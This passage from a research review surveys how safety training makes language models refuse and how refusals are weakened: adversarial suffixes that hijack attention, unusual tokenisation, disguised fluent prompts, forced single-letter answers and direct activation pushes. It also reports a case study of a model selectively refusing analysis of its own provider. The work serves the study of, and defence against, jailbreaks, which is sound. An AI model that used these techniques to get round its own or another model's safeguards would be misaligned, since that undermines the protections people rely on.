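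Lyu and colleagues prove that training changes mainly the early tokens if the base model predicts every later token with a probability above $1-\varepsilon$, for some small $\varepsilon$. Their bound on how strongly the later probabilities respond to training is proportional to $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$. They measured two Llama base models on 256 harmful requests and found that the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, in both refusals and harmful answers. But it settled at roughly 0.5. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ equals one, so the bound guarantees no reduction. The measurements support the weaker claim that the model learns less from later tokens than from early ones.

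### A stock sentence as a training target

A model's refusals can nearly all begin with the same words. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 harmful requests. Its refusals began with "I cannot fulfill" in 96% of cases and "I apologize" in the rest.

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, asked whether a model learns such a refusal differently from any other fixed sentence. They trained Llama-3-8B on a mix of harmful and harmless requests. The answer to every harmful request was the same refusal in one version and the same fluent but unrelated sentence in another. The model learned either sentence almost perfectly within about 100 steps, and also gave it in response to harmful requests it had not seen in training. Safe replies written for each request never collapsed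 into a single sentence.

The strength and direction of the training signal show a similar contrast:

| Target answer | Loss | Gradient size | Similarity to the refusal's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 6.74 | 58.6 | 1.00 |
| Arbitrary fixed sentence | 7.09 | 54.4 | 0.30 |
| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 4.30 | 26.2 | 0.23 |
| Reply written for the request | 1.23 | 7.3 | −0.05 |

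Training a model to give a stock refusal requires about as large a change to its weights as training it to give an arbitrary sentence, and the two changes are in partly similar directions. Tailored replies require much smaller changes because the model already assigns them a high probability. The measurement covers one batch of four requests and only the model's output matrix, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't separate the effects of length, relevance and likelihood.

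Models may more easily lose refusals that were easy to learn. After further training on harmless data, the share of harmful answers from a Mistral model rose from 24% to 87% if it had learned a stock refusal, and from 11% to 70% if it had learned tailored replies. The tailored version stayed safer, but its share of harmful answers rose almost as much. In a Qwen model, the tailored version's share rose slightly more than the stock version's, and the tailored version held up clearly better in only one of the three main comparisons. Much of its advantage came from starting at a safer level.

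Uniform openings may also explain part of the single refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) works out the training signal at the first token of a reply. If the refusal begins with token $r$, the gradient on the final-layer activation is

$$g = -w_r + Wp,$$

where $w_r$ is the vector the output matrix $W$ holds for that token and $p$ is the list of predicted probabilities. If every refusal begins with "I", every example contributes the same $-w_r$, and training pushes the activations for very different requests the same way.

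Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions that carry the variation in a set of vectors. For the target tokens alone, it equals one divided by the frequency of the most common opening, so it is 1 if all refusals start the same way and 4 if four openings are equally common. In OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, the activations behind refusals had stable ranks of about 1 to 3 across 60 prompts.

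Labunets then trained copies of the model to refuse 40 chemistry questions, varying the number of different first tokens in the refusals from 1 to 16. The copies were compared once their refusal rates were similar. With more varied openings, the stable rank was higher and removing a single direction suppressed fewer refusals. The questions stayed the same, so the wording of the refusals must have changed the geometry. The experiment covers only one small model and an artificial set of refusals.

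### Where reasoning models become vulnerable

A reasoning model begins with its reasoning, so its first token isn't the start of a refusal. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared three reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its outputs) with ordinary chat models from the same families. It measured how strongly the models' activations pointed along directions associated with refusal.

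While the models processed a harmful request, the signals in each pair were partly aligned. At the first generated token, the signal in the reasoning model fell sharply. Relative to the signal's average strength, the gap within each pair widened by 189% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 20% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 100% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Starting the Llama model's reasoning with a single safety-related word cut harmful answers from 37% to 4%, and doing the same in the smaller Qwen model cut them from 49% to 20%. Phrases of up to eight tokens did no better overall. A trained vector at the start of the reasoning worked better than the same kind of vector at the start of the prompt, leaving the Llama model with 2% harmful answers rather than 42%.

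These results don't show that the first token alone determines whether a model refuses. Most of the models' replies began with words such as "Okay", even when they ended in refusal. The experiments also compared only safety-related openings, so part of the benefit might come from replacing "Okay" with anything else.

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) looked for the point in the reasoning that determines whether a model refuses. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and generated the rest ten times, using prompts for which different lines of reasoning led to different outcomes. In the distilled Llama model, the first sentence often settled the outcome. For one request, they compared two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning. One led to refusal in all 15 continuations, and the other led to near-complete compliance across another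 15. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model trained to reason about safety rules, the outcome was settled more gradually.

The weak point can also come at the end of the reasoning. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracks a refusal score through the reasoning of several models. In those that did badly on safety tests, the score stayed high for most of the reasoning and fell over the last few tokens before the answer. Models that did better on the tests showed little or no fall. Yang and colleagues used a different method, comparing matched models on shared directions, whereas this study trained a classifier on the activations. A model could conceivably be weak both where it starts to reason and where it starts to answer.

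### Does a refusal persist?

The base models that continued a refusal after "I apologize" suggest that refusals sustain themselves once begun. But in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a Qwen coding model trained on harmful examples often abandoned refusals it had started. They sorted 110 harmful requests by the model's initial probability of refusing. Where that probability was 0.9 or more, 22 of 32 replies began as refusals and then turned harmful, as did 52 of 68 where it was between 0.6 and 0.9. The opening words keep a refusal going only if the model's later predictions still favour refusing, and the harmful training had evidently changed those predictions.

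A refusal might also make later refusals more likely because it stays in the context. In *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025), an automated system tried to get harmful content from several models over five turns. It succeeded in 54.7% of all conversations but in only 6.6% of those where the first reply was a refusal. However, those conversations may also have contained the requests that the models were most inclined to refuse anyway.

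Jordan (2026) ran a controlled test in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*. The 60 test questions asked for an opinion critical of some real institution, which models sometimes decline to give. Each of nine commercial models received a question directly, after an ordinary factual question on the same topic, or after it had declined a more extreme version. The figures below are the shares of questions answered by four of them:

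| Model | Asked directly | After an ordinary question | After declining a larger request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

An earlier refusal made Opus 5 much more likely to answer and the other three models less likely. But in those three, an earlier ordinary question that the model had answered lowered the later answer rate at least as much, so the drop can't be attributed to a refusal state that carries over between turns.

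The effect of an earlier refused request on an unrelated topic also varied between models. It raised the answer rate by 16.8 percentage points on Opus 5 and lowered it by 30.5 points on Haiku 4.5. If refusing put every model into a state that favoured more refusal, the answer rate should have fallen on both. However, these were mild opinion questions. On refused requests from public benchmarks, most of which asked for something usable such as instructions or code, an earlier refusal never significantly raised the answer rate.

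### Refusals under random sampling

Random choices of token can change how far a model complies with a harmful prompt. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts, running each prompt at four temperatures with five random seeds. Another model judged whether each reply refused, partly complied or fully complied. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one verdict across the 20 replies.

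Most prompts received the same verdict across all five seeds, and temperature had only a moderate effect. At temperature 0, between 5% and 12% of prompts received mixed verdicts. Sampling is off at that setting, so these differences come from small numerical variations in the hardware and from inconsistent judging. At temperature 1, 13% to 24% of prompts received mixed verdicts. Farid's GPT-2 loops were more sensitive to temperature, but sampling can break a loop at any token, while a refusal may be nearly certain to continue after its first few.

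The instability was concentrated in borderline cases. In Llama 3.1 8B, verdicts changed often for 89% of copyright-related prompts but for none of the 15 prompts about self-harm. For a borderline request, the first tokens of a refusal and of an answer may be almost equally likely, so a random draw can decide whether the model refuses without pushing it out of any basin.

Lee (2025) uses the language of states more directly in *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*. It is a case study of a single 86-turn conversation. The model readily analysed outside companies and fictional organisations but repeatedly said it was unable to do comparable work on its own provider or that provider's policies. Lee sorts the replies into normal performance, refusal and comments by the model on its own role, then describes the changes with a formula. In it, the tendency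 to refuse rises with the gap between "alignment pressure" $A$ and "competence" $C$:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(A-C)}},$$

where $\beta$ sets how sharply the tendency changes.

Lee infers both quantities from the conversation and presents the formula as a description, without claiming that the quantities exist inside the model. Refusals appeared when the topic became sensitive, so the topic alone could explain them. To show that the model's state mattered, a researcher would have to ask the same question after different histories, as Jordan did. The case study illustrates selective refusal over a long conversation but can't show how common it is or what causes it.

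### What escaping a refusal can mean

Unlike a repetition loop, which becomes more likely to continue with each cycle, a refusal has no cycle to reinforce it. Its words make further refusal likely for a while, but the model normally completes the refusal and ends its turn without any disturbance, after a few sentences or sometimes a few hundred tokens.

This makes "escape" ambiguous. If an altered prompt leads a model to open with an answer, the model has started from a different point and settled into a different response. This is compatible with two basins, but the model hasn't escaped from one because it never began to refuse. In the stricter sense, a model escapes when it starts to refuse and then reverses, as did the models that Tian and colleagues trained on harmful examples. Lyu and colleagues also found that text inserted partway through a refusal can redirect it. In this stricter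 sense, "return" would mean that the model goes back to refusing within the same reply.

Researchers who record only whether the whole reply was harmful can't distinguish a model that never began to refuse from one that began to refuse and then complied. These cases need different explanations, because a small change in two nearly tied logits may be enough to change the first token, whereas a model that reverses has to comply despite the refusal already in its context.

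### Early does not mean superficial

The divergence curve shows where in a reply safety training changes the output. It doesn't measure how much processing of the request leads to that change, so it can't establish that safety training is only a thin layer of polite phrases. A model passes the entire request through all its layers before it produces its first token, and Arditi and colleagues could read their refusal direction at the template tokens, before any reply existed.

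Refusals also depend on what a request asks for. Jordan took 265 requests for usable material, all of which models had sometimes refused, and rewrote them to ask for explanations of the same topics. The models then answered 263 of them on all four attempts. If the models had been reacting only to alarming topics, they would still have refused many of the rewritten requests.

A model can recognise a request as harmful without refusing it. Tian and colleagues trained simple classifiers on three models' activations at the end of each request. Even after harmful training had made the models comply with 97% to 98% of harmful requests, the classifiers ranked a harmful request above a harmless one more than 97% of the time. The classifiers may have relied partly on differences in vocabulary between the two sets of requests, and models don't necessarily use the information that a classifier can read.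 Still, the models returned to compliance without losing that information.

Shallow alignment is still a real weakness, because a model that has detected a harmful request may act on this only at the start of its reply. The recovery examples used 256 harmful requests, which are unlikely to have taught Llama 2 what counts as harmful. More plausibly, they trained the model to use, later in its reply, a distinction it could already make.

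## Random, ordinary and optimised text added to a prompt

Text added to a prompt is in place before the model writes its first word, so it can change whether a refusal begins but can't interrupt one. Researchers can directly test whether the strangeness of the text affects refusals by adding random, ordinary and optimised text to the same harmful requests and comparing the results.

### Small changes that weaken refusals

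Some changes to a prompt can weaken refusals even though nobody optimised them. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (Lin, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports that a trivial formatting change defeated refusals in most of the open models tested, but not in Llama 2 or Llama 3, and traces the effect to ordinary patterns in training text. *Mind the Inconspicuous* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that special end-of-text tokens shift both harmful and harmless prompts towards the boundary between refusing and answering. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck) shows that splitting the same text into tokens in an unusual way weakens refusals while preserving much of the text's meaning.

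These results don't all suggest that added text works because it is unusual. Lin and colleagues argue that the text is familiar, so the model continues it in a way it learned from ordinary documents. Shifting harmful and harmless prompts towards the same boundary makes them harder to tell apart, which is different from pushing a model out of refusal.

The tokenisation result is the best evidence that strange input itself reduces refusals, because the words of the request stay the same. But Geh and colleagues also found that models answered ordinary questions less accurately as the tokenisation became less standard. The models may refuse less partly because they are worse at recognising harmful requests.

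### Mismatched generalisation

A common explanation for such failures is mismatched generalisation, which means that a model's abilities extend to more kinds of input than its safety training does. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) credits the idea to a 2023 analysis by Wei and colleagues. Models learn to understand language from a large and varied body of text, but they learn to refuse from a much smaller set of examples. A model may therefore understand a request in an unfamiliar form without connecting it to the refusals it has learned. Unusual tokenisation fits this explanation because the model can still read the text but learned its refusals from text tokenised in the standard way.

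The same analysis also describes competing objectives, a kind of failure in which a prompt strengthens the model's tendency to be helpful until it outweighs the tendency to refuse. Such a prompt can be entirely in-distribution, because its content causes the failure.

Mismatched generalisation doesn't specify where safety training stops working. Safety training probably includes few harmful requests followed by random characters, so the simplest version of the idea predicts that random characters will defeat refusals. If they don't, refusals extend beyond the examples in the training data, and the explanation also needs to account for why only some unfamiliar inputs weaken refusals.

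### Anomalous tokens

Rare tokens are the most literal kind of out-of-distribution text. A model represents each token as a vector called an embedding, which it learns from text containing that token. A token that hardly ever appears in training may have an almost arbitrary embedding. According to *GlitchMiner* (2024), anomalous tokens often have unusually short or oddly placed embeddings and can produce repetitive, nonsensical or unrelated output. Adding a rare token to a prompt might therefore start a repetition loop instead of ending one.

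*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi et al., 2026) tested every token in several models' vocabularies on three simple tasks: repeating the token, spelling it and counting its characters. It classed a token as anomalous if the model failed any task, which was the case for 17% of the tokens in Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary and 12% of those in Qwen3.8-27B's. These figures probably overstate how many tokens are under-trained, because a model can miscount the characters in a token that it saw often in training.

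The string "fortawesome", for example, is a single anomalous token. A model described it as a fort-building game, but when a space split the string into ordinary tokens, the model correctly described a library of icons. Across ten models, replacing anomalous tokens with ordinary ones that spell the same text fixed the failure for an average of 85% of the anomalous tokens. Most of these failures therefore come from how the model represents the token rather than from the text.

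Neither study tests whether anomalous tokens affect refusals. Both cite earlier work for a link to unsafe output. A direct test would add under-trained tokens, common tokens and random strings of the same length to the same harmful requests. It would also have to check that the model still understood each request. A model that misreads a request may answer a different one, and a simple count of refusals would record this as compliance.

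### One optimised suffix against random ones

Adversarial suffixes usually look like gibberish, so random text of the same length is a natural control. Arditi and colleagues compared the two on Qwen 1.8B Chat, using 128 harmful requests that the model normally refused. They ran each request alone, with one optimised suffix, and with a new random suffix of the same length.

At the last template token before the reply, they measured how closely the residual stream $x$ pointed along the refusal direction $r$, using the cosine similarity:

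$$\cos(x, r) = \frac{x \cdot r}{\|x\|\,\|r\|}.$$

The similarity is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For $x = (3, 4)$ and $r = (2, 0)$, the similarity is $6/(5 \times 2)$, or 0.6.

The similarity was high for the harmful requests alone and stayed high with random suffixes. With the optimised suffix, it fell to about the level of a comparison set of 128 harmless requests. If strange text alone were enough to lower the similarity, the random suffixes should have lowered it too.

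The researchers then picked out the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction on harmful requests. These heads normally attended to the request, but with the optimised suffix they attended mostly to the suffix, and their contribution to the refusal direction fell sharply. Random suffixes had no comparable effect.

This experiment covers one suffix and one small model. It also can't show that the shift in attention caused the refusal signal to fall, because something earlier in the network could have caused both.

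Arditi and colleagues note that their result contrasts with earlier work by Zou and colleagues, in which adversarial suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. Both results could be correct if a suffix suppresses refusal without stopping the model from recognising harm. Tian and colleagues found that models trained on harmful examples also refused less but still recognised harm.

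### Six kinds of added text

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) examined the role of attention on a much larger scale, testing 1,200 optimised suffixes for Gemma 2 2B on 741 harmful requests. Each suffix had been optimised on a single request. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. All the suffixes look like gibberish, so that doesn't explain why some work on far more requests than others.

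To find out what makes a suffix effective, the researchers measured how much each part of the prompt contributes to the last template token. In a given layer, let $y_i$ be the vector that attention brings to this position from token $i$, added up over all heads, and let $y$ be the total from all tokens. The dominance score of a group of tokens $\mathcal{T}$, such as the suffix, is

$$D_{\mathcal{T}} = \frac{\left(\sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} y_i\right) \cdot y}{\|y\|^2}.$$

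The scores of all tokens add up to one. Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 1) and the request contributes (1, −1), for a total of (4, 0). The suffix then scores $12/16$, or 0.75, and the request scores 0.25. A token's score depends on both how strongly the position attends to it and what information the position receives from it.

The researchers compared six kinds of added text on 30 harmful requests:

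| Added text | Content | Explanation it helps to test |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Meaningless characters or unrelated words | Strangeness |
| Pointless | Ordinary prose, such as a historical fact | Irrelevant text |
| Styling | An instruction about format | Any added instruction |
| Harmless demand | A forceful instruction to begin with something harmless, such as a greeting | Forceful wording |
| Handwritten attack | A forceful instruction to cooperate | Pressure to comply |
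| Optimised | Text found by automated search | A more specific effect |

The optimised suffixes' dominance, averaged over the upper half of the layers, was more than 1.5 times that of the other kinds, including the handwritten attacks. When the optimised suffixes succeeded, the request contributed very little, a pattern Ben-Tov and colleagues call "hijacking". In one example, the request's influence began to fade after layer 7, and the suffix dominated after layer 15. A random suffix after the same request did not have this effect.

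The comparison rules out several simple explanations of hijacking, because neither random text nor forceful instructions came close to the dominance of optimised text. Handwritten attacks can also prevent a refusal, although their dominance is much lower, so the comparison doesn't show that hijacking is the only way to do it.

### Blocking the suffix and copying its effect

To test whether a high dominance score is just a side effect of compliance, Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful attempts and blocked different later parts of the text from attending to the suffix. Almost every attempt failed when they blocked the template tokens, but blocking other parts caused only occasional failures.

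The suffix was still in the prompt, just as strange as before, and the reply's tokens could still attend to it, so its presence alone was not enough to prevent a refusal. These suffixes worked only if their influence reached the template tokens.

The template tokens do more than determine the first word of the reply. When the researchers made the reply begin with an affirmative word, the block still caused nearly every attempt to fail. When they supplied a longer affirmative opening, the block still reversed more than 60% of the successes for most suffixes. The suffixes therefore do more than choose the opening, although their influence on the early tokens explains part of their effect.

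In the opposite experiment, the researchers tried to make failed attempts succeed. They used 300 pairs of prompts. Each pair contained the same request, once with a successful suffix and once with a failed one. Some of the failed suffixes were random and others were optimised. They copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one, without changing the failed prompt.

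This was enough to make the model comply in most cases. Also copying the outputs for the first few tokens of the reply increased the effect slightly, and copying beyond that added little. So the important change happens at the template tokens and the very start of the reply. But the copied outputs combine information from the whole prompt, so this experiment can't show whether the suffix contributes more or the request contributes less.

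Hijacking also helps to explain why some suffixes work on more requests than others. Across 350 suffixes, average dominance at layer 20 had a rank correlation of 0.55 (95% interval 0.47 to 0.62) with the share of requests on which a suffix worked. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that both measures put the suffixes in the same order. The relationship persisted when the researchers measured dominance only in prompts that the model had refused, so dominance is not just a by-product of compliance. However, the correlation is moderate and leaves much of the variation unexplained.

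Finally, the researchers weakened the strongest connections between the user's text and the template tokens. They ranked the connections by attention weight and reduced the top 1% to a tenth of their strength, without needing to know which part of the prompt was the suffix. They used sets of prompts on which about 60% of attempts normally succeeded:

| Model | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
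| Gemma 2 | 60% | 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 60% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 | 60% | 24% |

The suffixes' success rate fell by a factor of 2.5 to 6.4. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by at most 2.2 percentage points, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the restored refusals. The suffixes still sometimes worked, which suggests that they act partly through weaker connections or other routes.

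### The shift away from refusal

If optimised suffixes work by weakening the refusal signal, suffixes that weaken it more should be more likely to succeed. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, tested this on Qwen 2.5, Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3.2. For each model, they used 100 optimised suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests and tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, giving 990,000 combinations per model. A suffix transferred if it worked on a request it was not optimised for.

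Let $a$ be the activation at the end of the prompt without the suffix and $a'$ the activation with it. The researchers defined the push away from refusal as

$$\Delta = a \cdot r - a' \cdot r.$$

They also measured the sideways shift, which is how far the activation moved at right angles to the refusal direction. If $r = (1, 0)$ and a suffix moves the activation from (3, 1) to (1, 4), the push is 2 and the sideways shift is 3.

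A statistical model then predicted success from the push, the sideways shift and how strongly the request alone activated the refusal direction. The push was the strongest predictor in three of the four language models. The exception was Vicuna, where the request's own activation of the refusal direction mattered more. With the other measures at their averages, a push one standard deviation larger multiplied the odds of success by about 21 in Qwen and about 2.9 in Llama 3.2.

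The sideways shift only partly tests whether unusual activations weaken refusals regardless of their direction, because a large shift can move one natural activation to another. Considered alone, larger sideways shifts were associated with more success in all four models. When the researchers accounted for the push and the initial alignment, the effect shrank in Qwen and Llama 3.2 and turned negative in Vicuna and Llama 2, so direction matters more than the size of the shift.

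The least successful suffixes are also a useful control because they came from the same search as the successful ones. The three weakest in each model barely reduced the similarity to the refusal direction, while the three strongest reduced it substantially. So a suffix can look like gibberish, and even come from an automated search, but have little effect on refusal.

This evidence is correlational. The researchers measured the push just before the reply, so it is better understood as a step between the suffix and the answer than as a separate cause. Arditi and colleagues' method also selects the refusal direction for its ability to control refusals, which makes some correlation likely but doesn't guarantee that the push will be a better predictor than the sideways shift.

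### Ordinary text with a similar effect

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) found that fluent text often weakens the refusal signal too, so unfamiliar text isn't necessary for this effect. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations down into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers found some features associated with harm and others associated with refusal.

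Suppressing the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing random sets of 100 times as many features reduced it by only 5% and 19%. In these models, recognising harm therefore helps produce the refusal signal, but the two are distinct.

The researchers then studied fluent prompts that made harmful requests look harmless, and compared each with a plainly worded version that the model refused. The refusal features were 73% less active in Gemma and 40% less active in Llama when the disguised version succeeded, but only 18% and 10% less active when it failed.

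The successful prompts also reduced the harm features by 49% in Gemma, but by only 10% in Llama. Disguised wording may therefore reduce how strongly Gemma detects harm, but in Llama mainly weaken the link between detecting harm and refusing.

Short suffixes of readable words had a similar effect. They left the harmful request unchanged but presented its purpose differently, and reduced the refusal features by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama. In one example, a single ordinary word accounted for much of the drop.

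Yeo and colleagues found optimised gibberish ineffective in both models, but Ben-Tov and colleagues reported successes in models from the same two families. The results may be compatible, because many optimised suffixes work on only a small share of requests and the two groups judged success differently. The differing results are another reason not to treat gibberish as a reliable way to prevent refusals.

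*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* reports that the usual instruction to answer multiple-choice questions with one letter made Llama-3.1-8B much less likely to refuse questions on topics it often refused to discuss. The instruction reduced the probability that its response would open with a refusal from about 0.5 to 0.05, and the instruction's position in the prompt made little difference. A sentence that only assigned the model a role left the probability between 0.34 and 0.52.

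The researchers then disabled the attention heads that promoted the answer letter. The probability that the model would begin with a refusal rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05, whereas disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers had almost no effect. The instruction therefore works partly by promoting a different first token, which competes with the start of a refusal. The increase was small, and smaller still in Qwen3-8B. The result shows how a refusal can disappear, but not that the model would give detailed harmful help, because a single letter reveals much less than a written answer.

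### When the added text comes first

The attention account works less well when the optimised text comes before the request. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) compared the two positions in five open models and found neither consistently more effective. When the text came after the request, it received more attention in the later layers, in line with earlier work. When it came first, it received more attention only in the earlier layers, and attention in most layers remained mainly on the request even though the model complied.

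A possible explanation is that tokens can't attend to text that comes after them, so a suffix can't change the activations at the request's positions and has to affect later tokens more directly. Text placed before the request can change how the model represents the request itself. Later tokens may then attend to the request as usual but receive altered information from it. Eddoubi and colleagues did not test this explanation.

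The two groups also measured different things. Eddoubi and colleagues averaged the attention weights from tokens in the reply, while the dominance score measures what the last template token receives. Eddoubi and colleagues' results therefore show that a model can comply without high attention to the added text in later layers, but they don't contradict the blocking experiment, which showed that suffixes depend on the template tokens. They suggest combining attention measurements with refusal directions, which could reveal whether text in the two positions weakens the same signal in different ways.

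### Is compliance the more fragile state?

In Arditi and colleagues' experiment, adding random suffixes did not remove the refusal signal. This resembles the stability of an attractor-like state, but the harmful request was still in the prompt, as in most experiments on refusal, and could have sustained the signal.

The opposite test would start with a prompt on which an optimised suffix works and randomly change a few characters. If small edits usually restored the refusal, while similar edits to the original request left the refusal intact, compliance would be more fragile than refusal. The experiments described here don't make this comparison. They show only that targeted changes, such as blocking attention to the suffix or weakening the top 1% of connections, can restore refusals. Random changes of the same size might restore far fewer refusals.

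The results of random edits would also be hard to interpret, because they would change the prompt before the model began to comply. To test whether compliance itself is stable, researchers would have to let the model begin its answer and then disturb the text or the activations.

### Which kind of unfamiliarity matters?

The studies of anomalous tokens did not measure refusals, so there is little evidence about how rare tokens affect them. Many of the tokens that Lin and colleagues found effective are common in training text, so a token doesn't have to be rare to work.

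The controls are clearer evidence against the idea that unlikely sequences weaken refusals in general. Random suffixes are unlikely sequences, but they left the refusal signal high, while fluent prompts lowered it. The main exception is unusual tokenisation, which makes the token sequence unlikely without changing the words, and does weaken refusals. But it also reduces the model's comprehension, so it is uncertain how much of the effect comes from the sequence being unlikely.

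Unnatural activations are a more plausible explanation for the effect of optimised suffixes, whose dominance was unusually high even compared with that of influential suffixes on harmless requests. But an unusual attention pattern doesn't establish that the resulting activations lie outside their natural range. With an optimised suffix, the activations were about as similar to the refusal direction as those for harmless requests, so at least on this measure they became more like those of ordinary prompts that the model answers.

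Of the four senses of "out-of-distribution", absence from safety training has the most support because it can cover unusual tokenisation, disguised requests and optimised suffixes. But it is too broad to be a sufficient explanation, since random suffixes are probably absent from safety training too. Unfamiliar text seems to prevent a refusal only when it also weakens the refusal signal or promotes a competing answer, and familiar text can do both.

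## Disturbing activations directly

Experimenters can change a model's activations directly while it runs, rather than through a strange phrase whose exact effect on them nobody can choose in advance. This lets them vary the size and direction of a disturbance separately, and test more directly whether a refusal behaves like an attractor.

### Following a push through the layers

The simplest method adds a vector to the residual stream. If $x$ is the activation at some layer and position, $v$ is a vector of length one and $s$ is the strength of the push, the disturbed activation is

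$$x' = x + s\,v.$$

The remaining layers then process $x'$ as usual. The researcher also runs the same text without the push and compares the two runs by the distance between their activations at a later layer or by the difference in their next-token probabilities.

Adding a vector usually makes the activation longer as well as turning it. To avoid this, some researchers rotate the activation towards a chosen direction and keep its length the same. For an angle $\theta$,

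$$x(\theta) = \|x\|\,(\hat{x}\cos\theta + u\sin\theta),$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the activation scaled to length one and $u$ is a direction at right angles to it. If $x = (10, 0)$ and $u = (0, 1)$, a rotation of 30° gives about (8.7, 5).

The two methods can be compared by the angle through which they turn the activation. Adding a perpendicular vector turns the activation by about 27° if the vector is half as long as the activation, and by 45° if the two are equally long.

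### Flat regions with steep edges

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) recorded the activations $A$ and $B$ of two prompts after the first layer, at the last position. They then ran the first prompt again with $A + t(B-A)$ in place of $A$, gradually raising $t$ from 0 to 1, and measured how far the final activation moved.

This distance would rise in a straight line if the network responded in proportion to the push. For two prompts that began "The house at the end of the street was" and ended with either "very" or "in", the distance stayed almost flat, jumped partway along and then levelled off. The logits of the two prompts' top predictions changed in much the same way, so the jump reflects a change in what the model predicts. For prompts with more similar endings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the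 distance rose in a nearly straight line. Janiak and colleagues infer that such prompts share a region.

They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated book excerpts, using models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The typical curve was almost straight in untrained networks and became steeper with more training and in larger models. Training therefore creates these activation plateaus. The researchers saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma, although later work found plateaus in a Gemma model.

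Plateaus resist small pushes and give way abruptly to larger ones, as an attractor-like state should. But these plateaus correspond to different predictions for the next word, and the experiment covers a single forward pass, whereas a refusal lasts for many tokens.

### How later layers undo a push

A plateau could arise because later layers ignore a push or because they cancel it. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so a vector added early stays there at full size unless a later layer writes something that opposes it. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B by adding vectors for concepts such as betrayal. At each later layer $l$, they measured how much of the difference between the disturbed and undisturbed runs still pointed along the added vector:

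$$\big(x'^{(l)} - x^{(l)}\big) \cdot v.$$

This projection shrank roughly exponentially from layer to layer, and the activation turned back towards its undisturbed direction. The change in direction alone would be weak evidence, because activations tend to grow longer through the network, so a fixed push changes their direction less. The shrinking projection is stronger evidence, because it means later layers removed part of the push.

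By the time the activation recovered, the push had already affected other positions. When the researchers disturbed one of five sentences near the start of the network, all 32 attention heads in the next layer increased their attention most to that sentence, in every trial. In the last twelve layers, heads still did so 37% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. When the researchers asked the model to pick out the disturbed sentence from ten, it was right up to 88% of the time after early pushes but did no better than chance after late ones.

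Hahami and colleagues also found that a strong early push made the model more likely to say "yes" when they asked whether it had detected an injected thought. But the push had the same effect on factual questions whose answer was plainly "no". In one setting, it raised the logit of "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 for questions about injected thoughts and 3.22 for the factual questions. A push could likewise change the first word of a refusal by shifting the output in general, without affecting anything specific to refusal.

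### Why some directions matter more

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested a theory of why networks would cancel pushes. Networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap slightly, and each active feature causes faint, spurious activity along others. A network that computes with such features needs to suppress this interference without suppressing the features. If it does, a push along one feature should leave a plateau more easily than a push of the same size split between two features.

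The researchers rotated early-layer activations towards directions for concepts such as wealth, gender and various languages. For each direction, they found the push at which a late-layer activation had moved by a set amount. They then did the same for mixtures of two directions. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the pushes needed along each direction alone, and $m_1$ and $m_2$ the two parts of a mixture that is just large enough. The results closely fitted

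$$\left(\frac{m_1}{a_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{m_2}{a_2}\right)^p = 1.$$

If $p = 2$, pure directions have no advantage over mixtures. If $p$ is larger, mixtures need a bigger push. For an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions, the push has to be $2^{1/2-1/p}$ times as large as along one of them.

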